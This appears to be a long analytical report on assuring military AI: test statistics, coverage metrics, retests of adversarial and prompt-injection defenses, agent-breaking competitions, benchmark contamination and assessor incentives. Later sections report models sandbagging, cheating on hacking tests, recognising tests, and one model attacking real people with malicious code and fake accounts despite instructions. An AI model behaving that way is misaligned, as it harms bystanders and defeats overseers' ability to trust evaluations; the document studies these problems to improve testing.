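A language model's operating domain consists of tasks, users and source documents, rather than the contract's weather and terrain, and people often use such models for purposes they weren't trained for. According to the DoD guidebook, testers may therefore need to find out which other tasks a model can do reliably, as well as how it performs on the specified one. In February 2025 the guidebook described testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy".

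Written answers are also harder to score, because a human reader or a second model has to grade them, and graders disagree. The answer may change with the wording of the request or from one run to the next, so the assessor has to decide how many wordings and repetitions to try. Brundage and colleagues identify a further risk, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability during a test. They expect auditors to need access to a model's internals to investigate sandbagging.

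Agents are also harder to test because they act in sequences. An agent might collect vehicle sightings, look up each vehicle in a database and draft a patrol route. If it takes ten steps and gets each right 99% of the time, with independent errors and no corrections, about 10% of its runs will contain a mistake. A real agent's error rate may be lower if it corrects its mistakes, or higher if one mistake leads to others. Richard and colleagues therefore treat the whole chain of actions, including tool and memory use, as the thing to test. An agent that remembers earlier work can also change from one week to the next without a software update, and it may choose sources or tools that were absent from the test.

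In June 2026, the Department of War launched Agent Network, which will use agents to scan intelligence and present options to commanders, and promised "rigorous testing". Richard and colleagues conclude that existing methods cannot support broad claims about such systems, but that narrower claims are possible as methods mature. An assessor might support a claim about a limited mission, with hard limits enforced by other software while the agent runs, measured variation between runs and an expiry date for the evidence. A September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems (DoD, 2025) takes a similar approach, with continuous testing and certifications tied to particular tasks.

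### What three schemes require

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which express how much confidence an audit deserves, not how good the system is. A thorough audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time and access | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; interface access to several versions and some internal information | Problems that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
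| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years; full access to models and training data, continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
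| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The cost estimates are very uncertain. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered the first level achievable and expected the second to be ready by the middle of the year. They called the third very difficult and the fourth not yet feasible. They designed the levels for audits of whole companies that build general-purpose AI, so a buyer would have to adapt them for a drone camera. The main lesson still applies. An assessor who takes the vendor's word about the training data should say so, so that the buyer can give the verdict less weight.

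The Department of Defense manual has no such scale, but it calls for a wider examination of the product, covering the model, its data, the complete system, its operators and its resistance to attack. Test strategies must include model cards, along with data cards that document where the data came from. Test plans must distinguish real data from synthetic data and explain how the training data relate to the test data. Military programs and test organizations are responsible for these duties, and their disclosures go mainly to officials. A commercial assessor takes on the same duties only if its contract includes them.

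The UK's AI Model Arena, which Advai runs for the Ministry of Defence, is a faster way to compare competing products. The Defence AI Centre says the Arena can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security, against requirements that include the British directive on dependable AI. Suppliers receive feedback, and officials see the scores. Fawcett says the results also show how models fail, but does not say whether Advai examines the models' internals or training data. *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, the Ministry's public notice for the September 2026 drone competition, gives no measures or pass marks. It refers suppliers to an online session a week before the start for details of the dataset and the evaluation. Without those details, outsiders cannot judge how demanding the test was, though some secrecy is sensible.

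The three schemes would treat the haze problem differently. Pentagon testers would have to show that their mix of conditions represented operations. An auditor following Brundage and colleagues would have to explain the choice of mix well enough for someone else to repeat the work. The Arena gives every model identical tests, which is fair to the vendors but does not ensure that the mix suits the army's needs. Suppose a rival camera misses 0.9% of vehicles in clear air and only 2% in haze. With 5% haze in the test, the first camera wins, missing 0.725% of vehicles to the rival's 0.955%. With 30% haze, the rival wins, missing 1.23% to the first camera's 1.85%.

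## How many tests a reliability claim needs

The contract for the drone camera allows at most 1 missed vehicle in 100. It does not state how many vehicles the assessor must use in the test, or how confident the army needs to be in the result. A small test can easily mislead, because software that misses 1 vehicle in 10 would find every vehicle in a 10-vehicle test about 35% of the time.

### The failure-free rule

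Let *p* be the camera's true miss rate, the share of vehicles it would miss over unlimited use. If the vehicles are independent trials, the chance of finding any one of them is 1 − *p*, and the chance of finding *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An assessor who wants 95% confidence makes *n* large enough that a camera at the limit would get through without a miss at most 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

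Taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of trials:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

For a limit of 1 in 100, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.01005, or 298.07, so the assessor needs 299 vehicles without a miss. For small *p* the answer is close to 3 ÷ *p*. The 95% means that a camera at the limit would fail this test at least 95% of the time. A camera that passes does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on what the assessor knew about the camera beforehand.

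An assessor who wants to tolerate one miss has to add the chance of exactly one miss to the chance of none:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

For the camera, this raises the number to 473.

| Claimed miss rate, at 95% confidence | Trials with no misses | Trials with at most one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |
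| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

The assessor has to choose a plan before testing. If the assessor plans for 299 vehicles, sees a miss and then extends the test to 473, the camera gets two chances to pass. A camera with a miss rate exactly at the limit would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

These numbers are the minimum, and vendors with good systems will often fail tests this small. A camera that misses 1 vehicle in 200, half the permitted rate, would detect all 299 vehicles only 22% of the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how testers can set the number of cases using both the risk of accepting a bad system and the risk of rejecting a good one. By the standard approximation, a test needs about 2,600 vehicles to pass this camera 90% of the time and a camera at the permitted limit only 5% of the time.

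A test result can also make software look more reliable than it is. If the software misses 8 of 1,000 vehicles, its observed miss rate is 0.8%, which is within the contract limit. But software with a true miss rate of exactly 1% would do at least that well about a third of the time. The assessor can claim a miss rate below 1 in 100 with 95% confidence only if the software misses at most 4 of the 1,000 vehicles.

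*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies the failure-free rule to AI that turns written descriptions into formal engineering models. The method succeeded in all 604 cases, which puts its failure rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. The paper limits this claim to cases drawn from the same mixture as those it tested.

### How military use breaks the assumptions

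The rule is valid only if the trials are independent, come at random from real use, and measure a system that stays the same.

The 300 frames that show a single passing truck are not 300 independent trials, because software that misses it in one frame will probably miss it in the next. Vehicles in a convoy are not fully independent either, because they share light, road and dust. Suppose the assessor films 300 vehicles in 30 convoys of 10, and results within a convoy have a correlation of 0.5. The usual statistical correction divides 300 by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 55 independent vehicles. Even if the software missed none of them, the test would only support a claim that its miss rate is below about 1 in 19.

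Independence is even harder to achieve with AI agents, because each step in a task affects the next. Richard and colleagues warn that such related errors can make a result look more certain than it is, even when the average is usable.

Armies also fight in places where nobody has collected test data. Suppose 2% of the vehicles in a new region are of types or in settings that the test didn't include. The test results don't rule out the camera missing all of them. Even if the camera meets the 1% limit on everything else, its overall miss rate could be as high as 0.98 × 1% + 2%, or 2.98%.

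An enemy can do much more damage by choosing the inputs. Suppose a type of camouflage netting always defeats the camera and covers 1 vehicle in 1,000 when the assessor collects the pictures. A random sample of 299 vehicles has a 74% chance of including none with that netting. Once the enemy discovers the weakness, it can put the netting on every truck, and the camera will miss them all. The original test may still have measured the miss rate correctly for the traffic at the time. The separate tests under deliberate attack are meant to find such weaknesses.

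Updates cause a different problem because they change the system after the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad repair can make software worse by any amount, so the tester has to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure to be as confident as before. By the same reasoning, a vendor that retrains the camera every month would need to test it on 299 fresh vehicles each time, unless it had good grounds for carrying over the old result. Pentagon rules provide little help in deciding when to test again. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced an imaginary AI program through the department's main process for buying software and found weak or absent guidance on what should trigger retraining and how to manage declining performance.

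### What coverage measures count

A coverage measure tracks how much of something the tests have exercised, not how often the system fails. Code coverage, the traditional version, is the share of a program's lines or branches that run during testing. It is of little use for the camera's model because a neural network runs almost the same code on every picture. A few pictures can execute nearly all of that code without revealing much about how the network behaves.

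Pei and colleagues therefore proposed neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017). A neuron is one of the many small computing units in a network, and it is active when its output rises above a chosen threshold:

neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test input activates ÷ all neurons

In their experiments, a standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons, depending on the network. Coverage also depends heavily on the activation threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons in which the same input achieves 67% coverage at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75.

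Assessors can also count combinations of conditions, which requires no access to the model. Suppose the army describes its operating domain by ten conditions, such as haze, light and terrain, with four settings each. There are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, full combinations, so testers often aim to include every pair of settings, such as thick haze with low sun. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 combinations of settings, which makes 720 pairs of settings. Each test includes 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover all 720.

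A vendor could then truthfully report 100% pair coverage after testing about 0.003% of all possible combinations. Testing every pair is a sensible way to find faults that depend on one or two conditions, but it is weaker against faults that depend on three, such as one that appears only in thick haze, with low sun, over gravel. There are 7,680 possible combinations of three settings, and 30 tests can include at most 3,600 of them.

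Pair coverage also differs from a reliability claim because a single success in each pair is almost no evidence of the miss rate there. To claim a miss rate of 1 in 100 separately for every pair, the assessor would need each pair to appear in 299 independent trials, which takes at least 4,784 vehicles. A separate claim for every full combination would take more than 313 million vehicles.

Coverage figures don't measure the chance of meeting a new kind of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a way to limit that chance. The developer runs the system on independent inputs, checks each output for failures and records whether each failure belongs to a class already seen. The developer is meant to release the system only when a previously unseen failure is unlikely enough. The result depends on how the assessor sorts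 the failures. An assessor who treats every miss in haze as one class will encounter fewer new classes, and stop sooner, than one who counts missed vans and missed trucks separately. Another way to estimate what remains undiscovered is to plant known faults and count how many the assessor finds.

### Whether neuron coverage predicts faults

Neuron coverage would be valuable to a buyer if tests that activated more neurons also found more faults, but most of the evidence suggests they don't.

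Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 image-recognition networks. They attacked each one with three methods that alter pictures slightly to cause mistakes, then retrained it on the results, which gave them 100 models in all. The correlation between coverage and robustness was limited, and raising coverage did not improve robustness. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for earlier, more favorable results. Researchers had generated their high-coverage tests by searching for inputs that fool the network, and the search, rather than the high coverage, had probably found the faults.

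Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the idea more directly by altering attack methods so that they also activated more neurons. They generated 2,095 sets of tests for eight models, including two that steer cars. Of 64 comparisons, only 2 showed a strong positive relationship between coverage and finding faults, while 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the test pictures less realistic. The researchers describe these results as correlations and do not conclude that coverage is a useless measure.

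A later replication gives some reason to keep coverage as a supplement. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), tests designed to raise coverage found fewer defects than attacks that use a model's internals to calculate damaging changes. But retraining on those attacks did not repair the defects the coverage-driven tests had found, so the two methods seem to find different problems.

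Newer versions of the measure have their own weaknesses. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) examined a leading version based on how widely neurons' outputs vary. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the assessor has tested more. A proposed correction ignores tests that lower the score, but the score then changes with the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in their experiments. The measure also has no maximum, so assessors cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

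Language models give similar results. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared inputs that caused errors with inputs that contained similar but harmless changes, such as misspellings. The inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage. With a low threshold, ordinary inputs alone activated every neuron in one model, so its coverage score could not rise further. The measures worked better for identifying varied sets of tests, succeeding in 26 of 33 configurations under one definition of variety and 30 of 33 under another.

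Variety in the inputs may be more useful to measure. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) reports that the best measure of how much test images differed from one another had correlations of mostly 0.25 to 0.4 with the number of distinct faults found. Neuron coverage usually had no statistically significant relationship with that number. The correlations for variety are modest, but an assessor can measure it without seeing inside the vendor's model.

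Many of these studies used small pictures of digits or everyday objects and counted deliberately caused errors as faults, so they do not establish how the measures would perform on aerial video. Even so, given their results, the burden of proof is on a vendor that offers high neuron coverage as evidence of reliability.

### Failures too rare to test for

A limit of 1 miss in 100 is easy to test compared with the limits some systems require. To show that a weapon's software would mistake a civilian bus for a military vehicle at most once in a million sightings, an army would need about 3 million independent sightings without a mistake. A person who checked one every ten seconds would take more than 8,000 hours.

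Safety requirements for aircraft are much stricter. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a system whose probability of failure during a 10-hour mission may be no more than one in a billion. Its average time to failure would have to be about 10 billion hours. Observing one failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

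They also examined two apparent shortcuts. The first is to fix bugs as they are found and use the falling failure rate to predict future reliability. But the remaining bugs are increasingly rare and take longer to find. For one experimental program, the trend implied that developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The second shortcut is to have several teams write separate versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions on a million inputs and found that versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Camera models trained on similar pictures could easily share weaknesses too.

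Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can try ten a second, the million years of testing shrink to about 16 months. The drone camera already processes many pictures a second, so the exception doesn't apply to it.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a person should believe after a period without failures. For someone who starts with no useful knowledge of the system, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure is:

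*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has a one-half chance of running another 1,000 without failure and about a 9% chance of running another 10,000. Military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civilian ones, because armed forces accept more complex technology in exchange for protection from the enemy.

Others have sometimes cited this work as proof that testing can never support claims beyond about 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject that reading in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing.

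### Evidence beyond the test

Assessors usually know something about a product before they test it. The vendor may have built good cameras before, for example, and that record is evidence about the new one. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how much confidence such a record justifies. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed again is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After ten successes this is 11 in 12, which still leaves an 8% chance of failure. The calculation also applies only if the new product resembles the old ones, and software engineers have no accepted measure of similarity. An assessor can be very confident after a short test only if they were almost that confident before it.

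*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues for stating an expert's doubt formally. Even a small doubt can greatly raise the estimated failure rate. Suppose an expert is 95% sure that the camera misses no more than 1 vehicle in 100, but can't say how many it misses if that is wrong. In the worst case, it would then miss every vehicle, so the chance of missing the next one is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05, or nearly 6%.

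Simulation can supply far more trials. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that faster computers had made very long tests practical, but that doubts about the testing equipment and the method for judging each answer's correctness then became more important. An army could simulate 3 million buses in a day and learn little if real buses looked different from the simulated ones. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* recommends combining simulation with its sampling method because labeled real data takes a long time to collect.

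Formal proof can cover every input at once, but only for a property that someone can write down exactly. Engineers might prove that every mark the camera produces reaches the operator's screen, but not that the camera finds every vehicle, because they have no complete specification to prove that against. Littlewood and Strigini add that a proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, which may be inaccurate.

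Monitoring in use avoids part of the sampling problem, because the data come from actual missions. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) include such monitoring among the established engineering methods they adapt to AI, and note that average benchmark accuracy does not measure reliability. Richard and colleagues conclude that for AI agents, some of the evidence can only come from monitoring after deployment, so the decision to field a system has to be kept under review.

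Monitoring the camera would take deliberate effort. Operators notice false alarms, but nothing on the screen marks a missed vehicle, so a log of complaints would leave out the failures that matter most. Each month, the army could have people label a random sample of mission footage and compare their labels with the software's. About 300 independent vehicles without a miss would support the contract's claim for that month's conditions and that version of the model. Because this evidence would arrive only after crews had relied on the camera, the army has a reason to begin with missions where a missed vehicle would do little harm.

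## What happened when tested AI systems were tested again

Researchers have retested image recognition software, language models and AI agents under different conditions to see whether passing a test predicts later performance. The systems usually do worse the second time, and how much worse depends mostly on what the testers changed.

### The same models on new pictures

The mildest way to retest an image classifier is to give it new pictures of the same kind. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of two standard photograph collections, following the original procedures as closely as possible, and ran a broad range of existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Models that did better on the old pictures also did better on the new ones, and the researchers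 attributed the drop to slightly harder pictures rather than to developers tuning their models to test sets that had been reused for almost a decade. A leaderboard like the UK's AI Model Arena could therefore rank products correctly and still overstate how well all of them will work.

Accuracy falls further when the scene changes. For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues collected 50,000 photographs of everyday objects, varying the camera angle, background and orientation of each object. Models scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these photographs than on ImageNet.

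*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Tucker, 2021) describes experimental US Air Force software for recognizing targets. The software first received data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. When it received data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time, according to an Air Force general. Its confidence scores implied 90%. Testing worked as it should in this case, because the second sensor's data exposed the failure while the software was still experimental.

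Manson (2024), in *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, reported that people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis project, did so about 60% of the time. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in snow. Both the Air Force and the Maven figures reached the public through journalists, without the sample sizes needed to calculate a margin of error. Armed forces have a sound reason to keep such details secret, since a list of the conditions in which a camera fails would help an enemy.

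### Defenses that failed against a determined attacker

AI systems said to resist deliberate manipulation have a long record of failing when tested again. In the early cases, which concerned image recognition, researchers would publish a defense (a change to a model or its inputs meant to stop manipulated pictures from fooling it) along with a test in which few attacks succeeded. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from a leading machine learning conference and broke six completely and one partly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues retested 13 more and got past all of them, although the developers had tried to account for attackers who adapt to the defense.

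Defenses for language models have done no better. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden, and prompt injections, in which someone else hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a captured document. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 recent defenses of varied design. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. In the retest, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

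Two of the 12 defenses, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, try to keep a model's attention on the user's request. Attacks from a standard list succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but attacks the researchers adapted to each defense succeeded more than 95% of the time. Participants in an online competition made 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

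The second testers used stronger attacks. Developers had often reused fixed lists of known attacks, or run general-purpose attack software with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker who adapts to the defense and has plenty of computing power. They did not estimate how often real attackers would do this, so the 90% figure does not predict how often the defenses would fail in use. But an army's enemies have large budgets and strong motives, so the harder test is more relevant. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites another retest, by Zhan and colleagues in 2025, in which all eight published defenses against prompt injection failed more than half the time.

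These retests are only weak evidence of bias. The developers had a reason to want their own defenses to do well, but reusing a fixed list of attacks also takes little effort and was common practice. An assessor with no stake in the outcome would have obtained the same near-zero figure from the same list. To detect bias, a study would have to keep the test the same and vary who pays for it, which none of these studies did.

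### Public competitions to break AI agents

A public competition can recruit far more attackers than an assessor could hire. Gray Swan AI, a security startup, ran one in March and April 2025 with the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute). According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated settings, such as shopping for a customer or handling medical records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke its rules repeatedly. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the model. That difference matters for a military agent that reads intelligence reports, because much of its input comes from outside.

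A later competition defined success more strictly. An attack had to make the agent take a harmful action without leaving any sign of it in the agent's final message to the user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

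Attackers can keep trying, and if each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one of 500 attempts will succeed about 92% of the time. Successes also rose roughly in line with attempts, so the participants showed no sign of running out of weaknesses to find. However, they could see the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to a single attack of this kind. The models date from 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to current products.

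In the 2025 competition, a model's robustness was only weakly related to its size or ability, so a more capable model is not necessarily harder to manipulate. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on other models, especially those from the same developer. An army that uses one model to check another may therefore remove less risk than it expects.

Some of the models in that competition were not yet on the market, so testers found their weaknesses before release. AI developers also helped sponsor both competitions, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the 2026 paper. The organizers still published each model's failure rate by name, so sponsorship did not prevent unfavorable results. But these contests were public, gave prizes for successful attacks and hid the models' names from participants, and a private assessment may do none of these things.

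### A benchmark that stopped measuring ability

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model receives a bug report and the project's code, writes a repair, and succeeds if the repair passes automatic tests. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove faulty ones. Many developers reported their scores on it when they released new models.

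In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that the bug report did not, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the bug report had not mentioned.

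OpenAI audited problems that a model had struggled with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. About 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, were flawed, and the 362 that were not audited may contain more. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page from a research group that runs the benchmark itself, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to tell good models apart.

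Models had also seen some of the answers. When OpenAI questioned its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, each could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement for certain problems. Prior exposure raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so nobody can tell how much of a score reflects ability. OpenAI competes with the other two companies and had an interest in how people judged the benchmark, but it published examples of the models' answers, including its own model's.

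This could happen without anyone cheating. The 2024 reviewers tried to remove bad problems but missed many, and developers train models on public code that includes the answers. Similarly, if an assessor tested a drone camera on pictures from public footage, the vendor might have trained its system on the same pictures without either side knowing.

Scores can also change when the model and the problems stay the same. When Epoch AI upgraded its test software in February 2026 and raised the limits on how much text a model could process, the models' scores improved significantly. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* summarizes a similar finding, that AI agents appear more capable when testers let them use more computing power. The institute also announced in July 2026 that it had found cheating by models in all of its tests of hacking ability. A buyer comparing scores from two assessors should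 therefore ask what tools and limits each one used, and whether anyone checked how the model got its answers.

### Keeping the test data secret

One remedy for leaked answers is to test models on unpublished data. In July 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, launched a program to do this. According to its road map (NIST, 2026), outside organizations supply a dataset and a task, and developers volunteer their models. The agency runs the models on the hidden data in a closed environment, so that developers cannot train on the test. It then publishes each model's name and scores, with a measure of uncertainty.

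The program is still small. It began with results from a single model and three tests, which cover image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. The agency eventually wants hundreds of tests and enough security to hold controlled unclassified information, a category of sensitive government data. An army could then submit some unclassified drone footage.

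Hidden data would deal with the memorization that OpenAI found, but not with faulty answer keys. Secrecy might make faulty keys harder to correct, because OpenAI's engineers found the bad tests by reading them, and few outsiders could read hidden tests. The program is also voluntary, so a vendor with a weak product can choose not to take part.

### Models that recognize a test

Even a secret test loses value if the system can tell that it is in a test and behaves differently. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and switch temporarily to a cleaner mode. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, calculate how much a passed test is worth with and without such behavior. They imagine an AI coding assistant with a 50% chance of being "misaligned", which here means inclined to write insecure code. A misaligned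 assistant does so in 1% of tasks, at random. If the assistant passes 1,000 tests, the chance that it is misaligned falls below 1 in 20,000:

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ÷ (1 + 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 0.00004

If a misaligned assistant recognizes every test and behaves well in it, it passes as often as an aligned one, so passing leaves the chance that an assistant is misaligned at 50%. The result is nearly the same if a misaligned assistant recognizes 99 tests in 100. It would then write insecure code in only 1 test in 10,000, and 1,000 passed tests would lower the chance from 50% to about 47.5%.

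Current models recognize some tests. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioral tests.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a simulation. In July 2026 AISI was testing the hacking ability of a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, when the model tried to attack real people outside the exercise. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, it often described the maintainer as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation. They put up to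 16 pieces of information in the model's working notes, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

As the researchers made more additions, the model more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An assessor who would have failed the model after watching it work could have passed it after only asking it questions.

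Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked despite saying that an attack would do harm. The exception, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But it also reasoned more often that it might be in a test, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain the improvement. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

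More realistic tests can make it harder for models to recognize that they are being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models acting as coding assistants would sabotage safety research, using simulations that the models could not reliably distinguish from real use. UK AISI still lists models' awareness of tests as an important limitation of its work on sabotage.

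Failed tests are easier to interpret than passed ones. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 believed much the same while it was targeting real people. Good behavior is weaker evidence if the model suspects a test. A drone camera cannot suspect a test, but a dishonest vendor could program it to detect test footage, as Volkswagen programmed its cars to detect emissions tests. An honest assessor could miss this kind of fraud.

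### Independent testing of the Pentagon's newest models

The Pentagon has bought general-purpose models from commercial developers while cutting back one of its own sources of independent testing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, criticized the Pentagon for halving the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees tests of equipment under realistic conditions. The office publishes an annual report but has included some findings only in a restricted edition.

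Khlaaf was responding to four contracts that the CDAO had awarded for commercial frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. She said that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the CDAO took to award these contracts. She argued from public evaluation results that the models would probably fall short of the usual standards for critical military systems. She accepted that some experimental contracts might not need such checks, but the CDAO had said these models would address critical national security challenges. Her argument concerns missing assessments, and she cited no military tests that the models had failed.

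She also pointed to Grok, xAI's model, which praised Adolf Hitler after its developer changed its standing instructions. Editing some text was enough to change the model's behavior, so a favorable test from the week before would have been of little use. Military buyers also cannot rely on developers alone to test their models. Richard and colleagues note that both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures in their evaluation programs in July 2026. Khlaaf argues that independent assessment of companies' claims has always been a core requirement for military systems. With a smaller government test office, commercial firms may do more of that work.

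## How payment and choice of assessor can bias a verdict

Economists developed much of the theory of paid verdicts by studying credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay. Under the issuer-pays model, the borrower pays for the rating of its own debt, and investors use the rating to decide what to buy. Before 2008 the agencies gave their top grade to many securities built from bundled loans, and from 2007 they downgraded large numbers of them. A vendor-paid assessment has the same structure as issuer-pays, with the vendor as the borrower, the assessor as the agency and the military as the investor.

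### What an assessor gains and risks by passing a bad system

Suppose an assessor has tested the drone camera and knows that it misses too many vehicles. If the assessor fails the camera, it loses business worth *B* in profit. If it passes the camera, it keeps that business but risks a loss, *L*, should someone later trace the false pass to it. Let *q* be the chance of that happening. A false pass then pays when:

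*B* > *qL*

If *B* is £300,000 and *L* is £2 million, honesty pays only if *q* exceeds 15%. For anyone to trace a false pass, the camera has to fail in use, someone has to notice, and someone has to blame the assessment instead of the weather or the operator. If the chances of these are 50%, 50% and 40%, *q* is 10%. The expected loss is then £200,000, so the assessor can expect to gain £100,000 by passing a bad camera.

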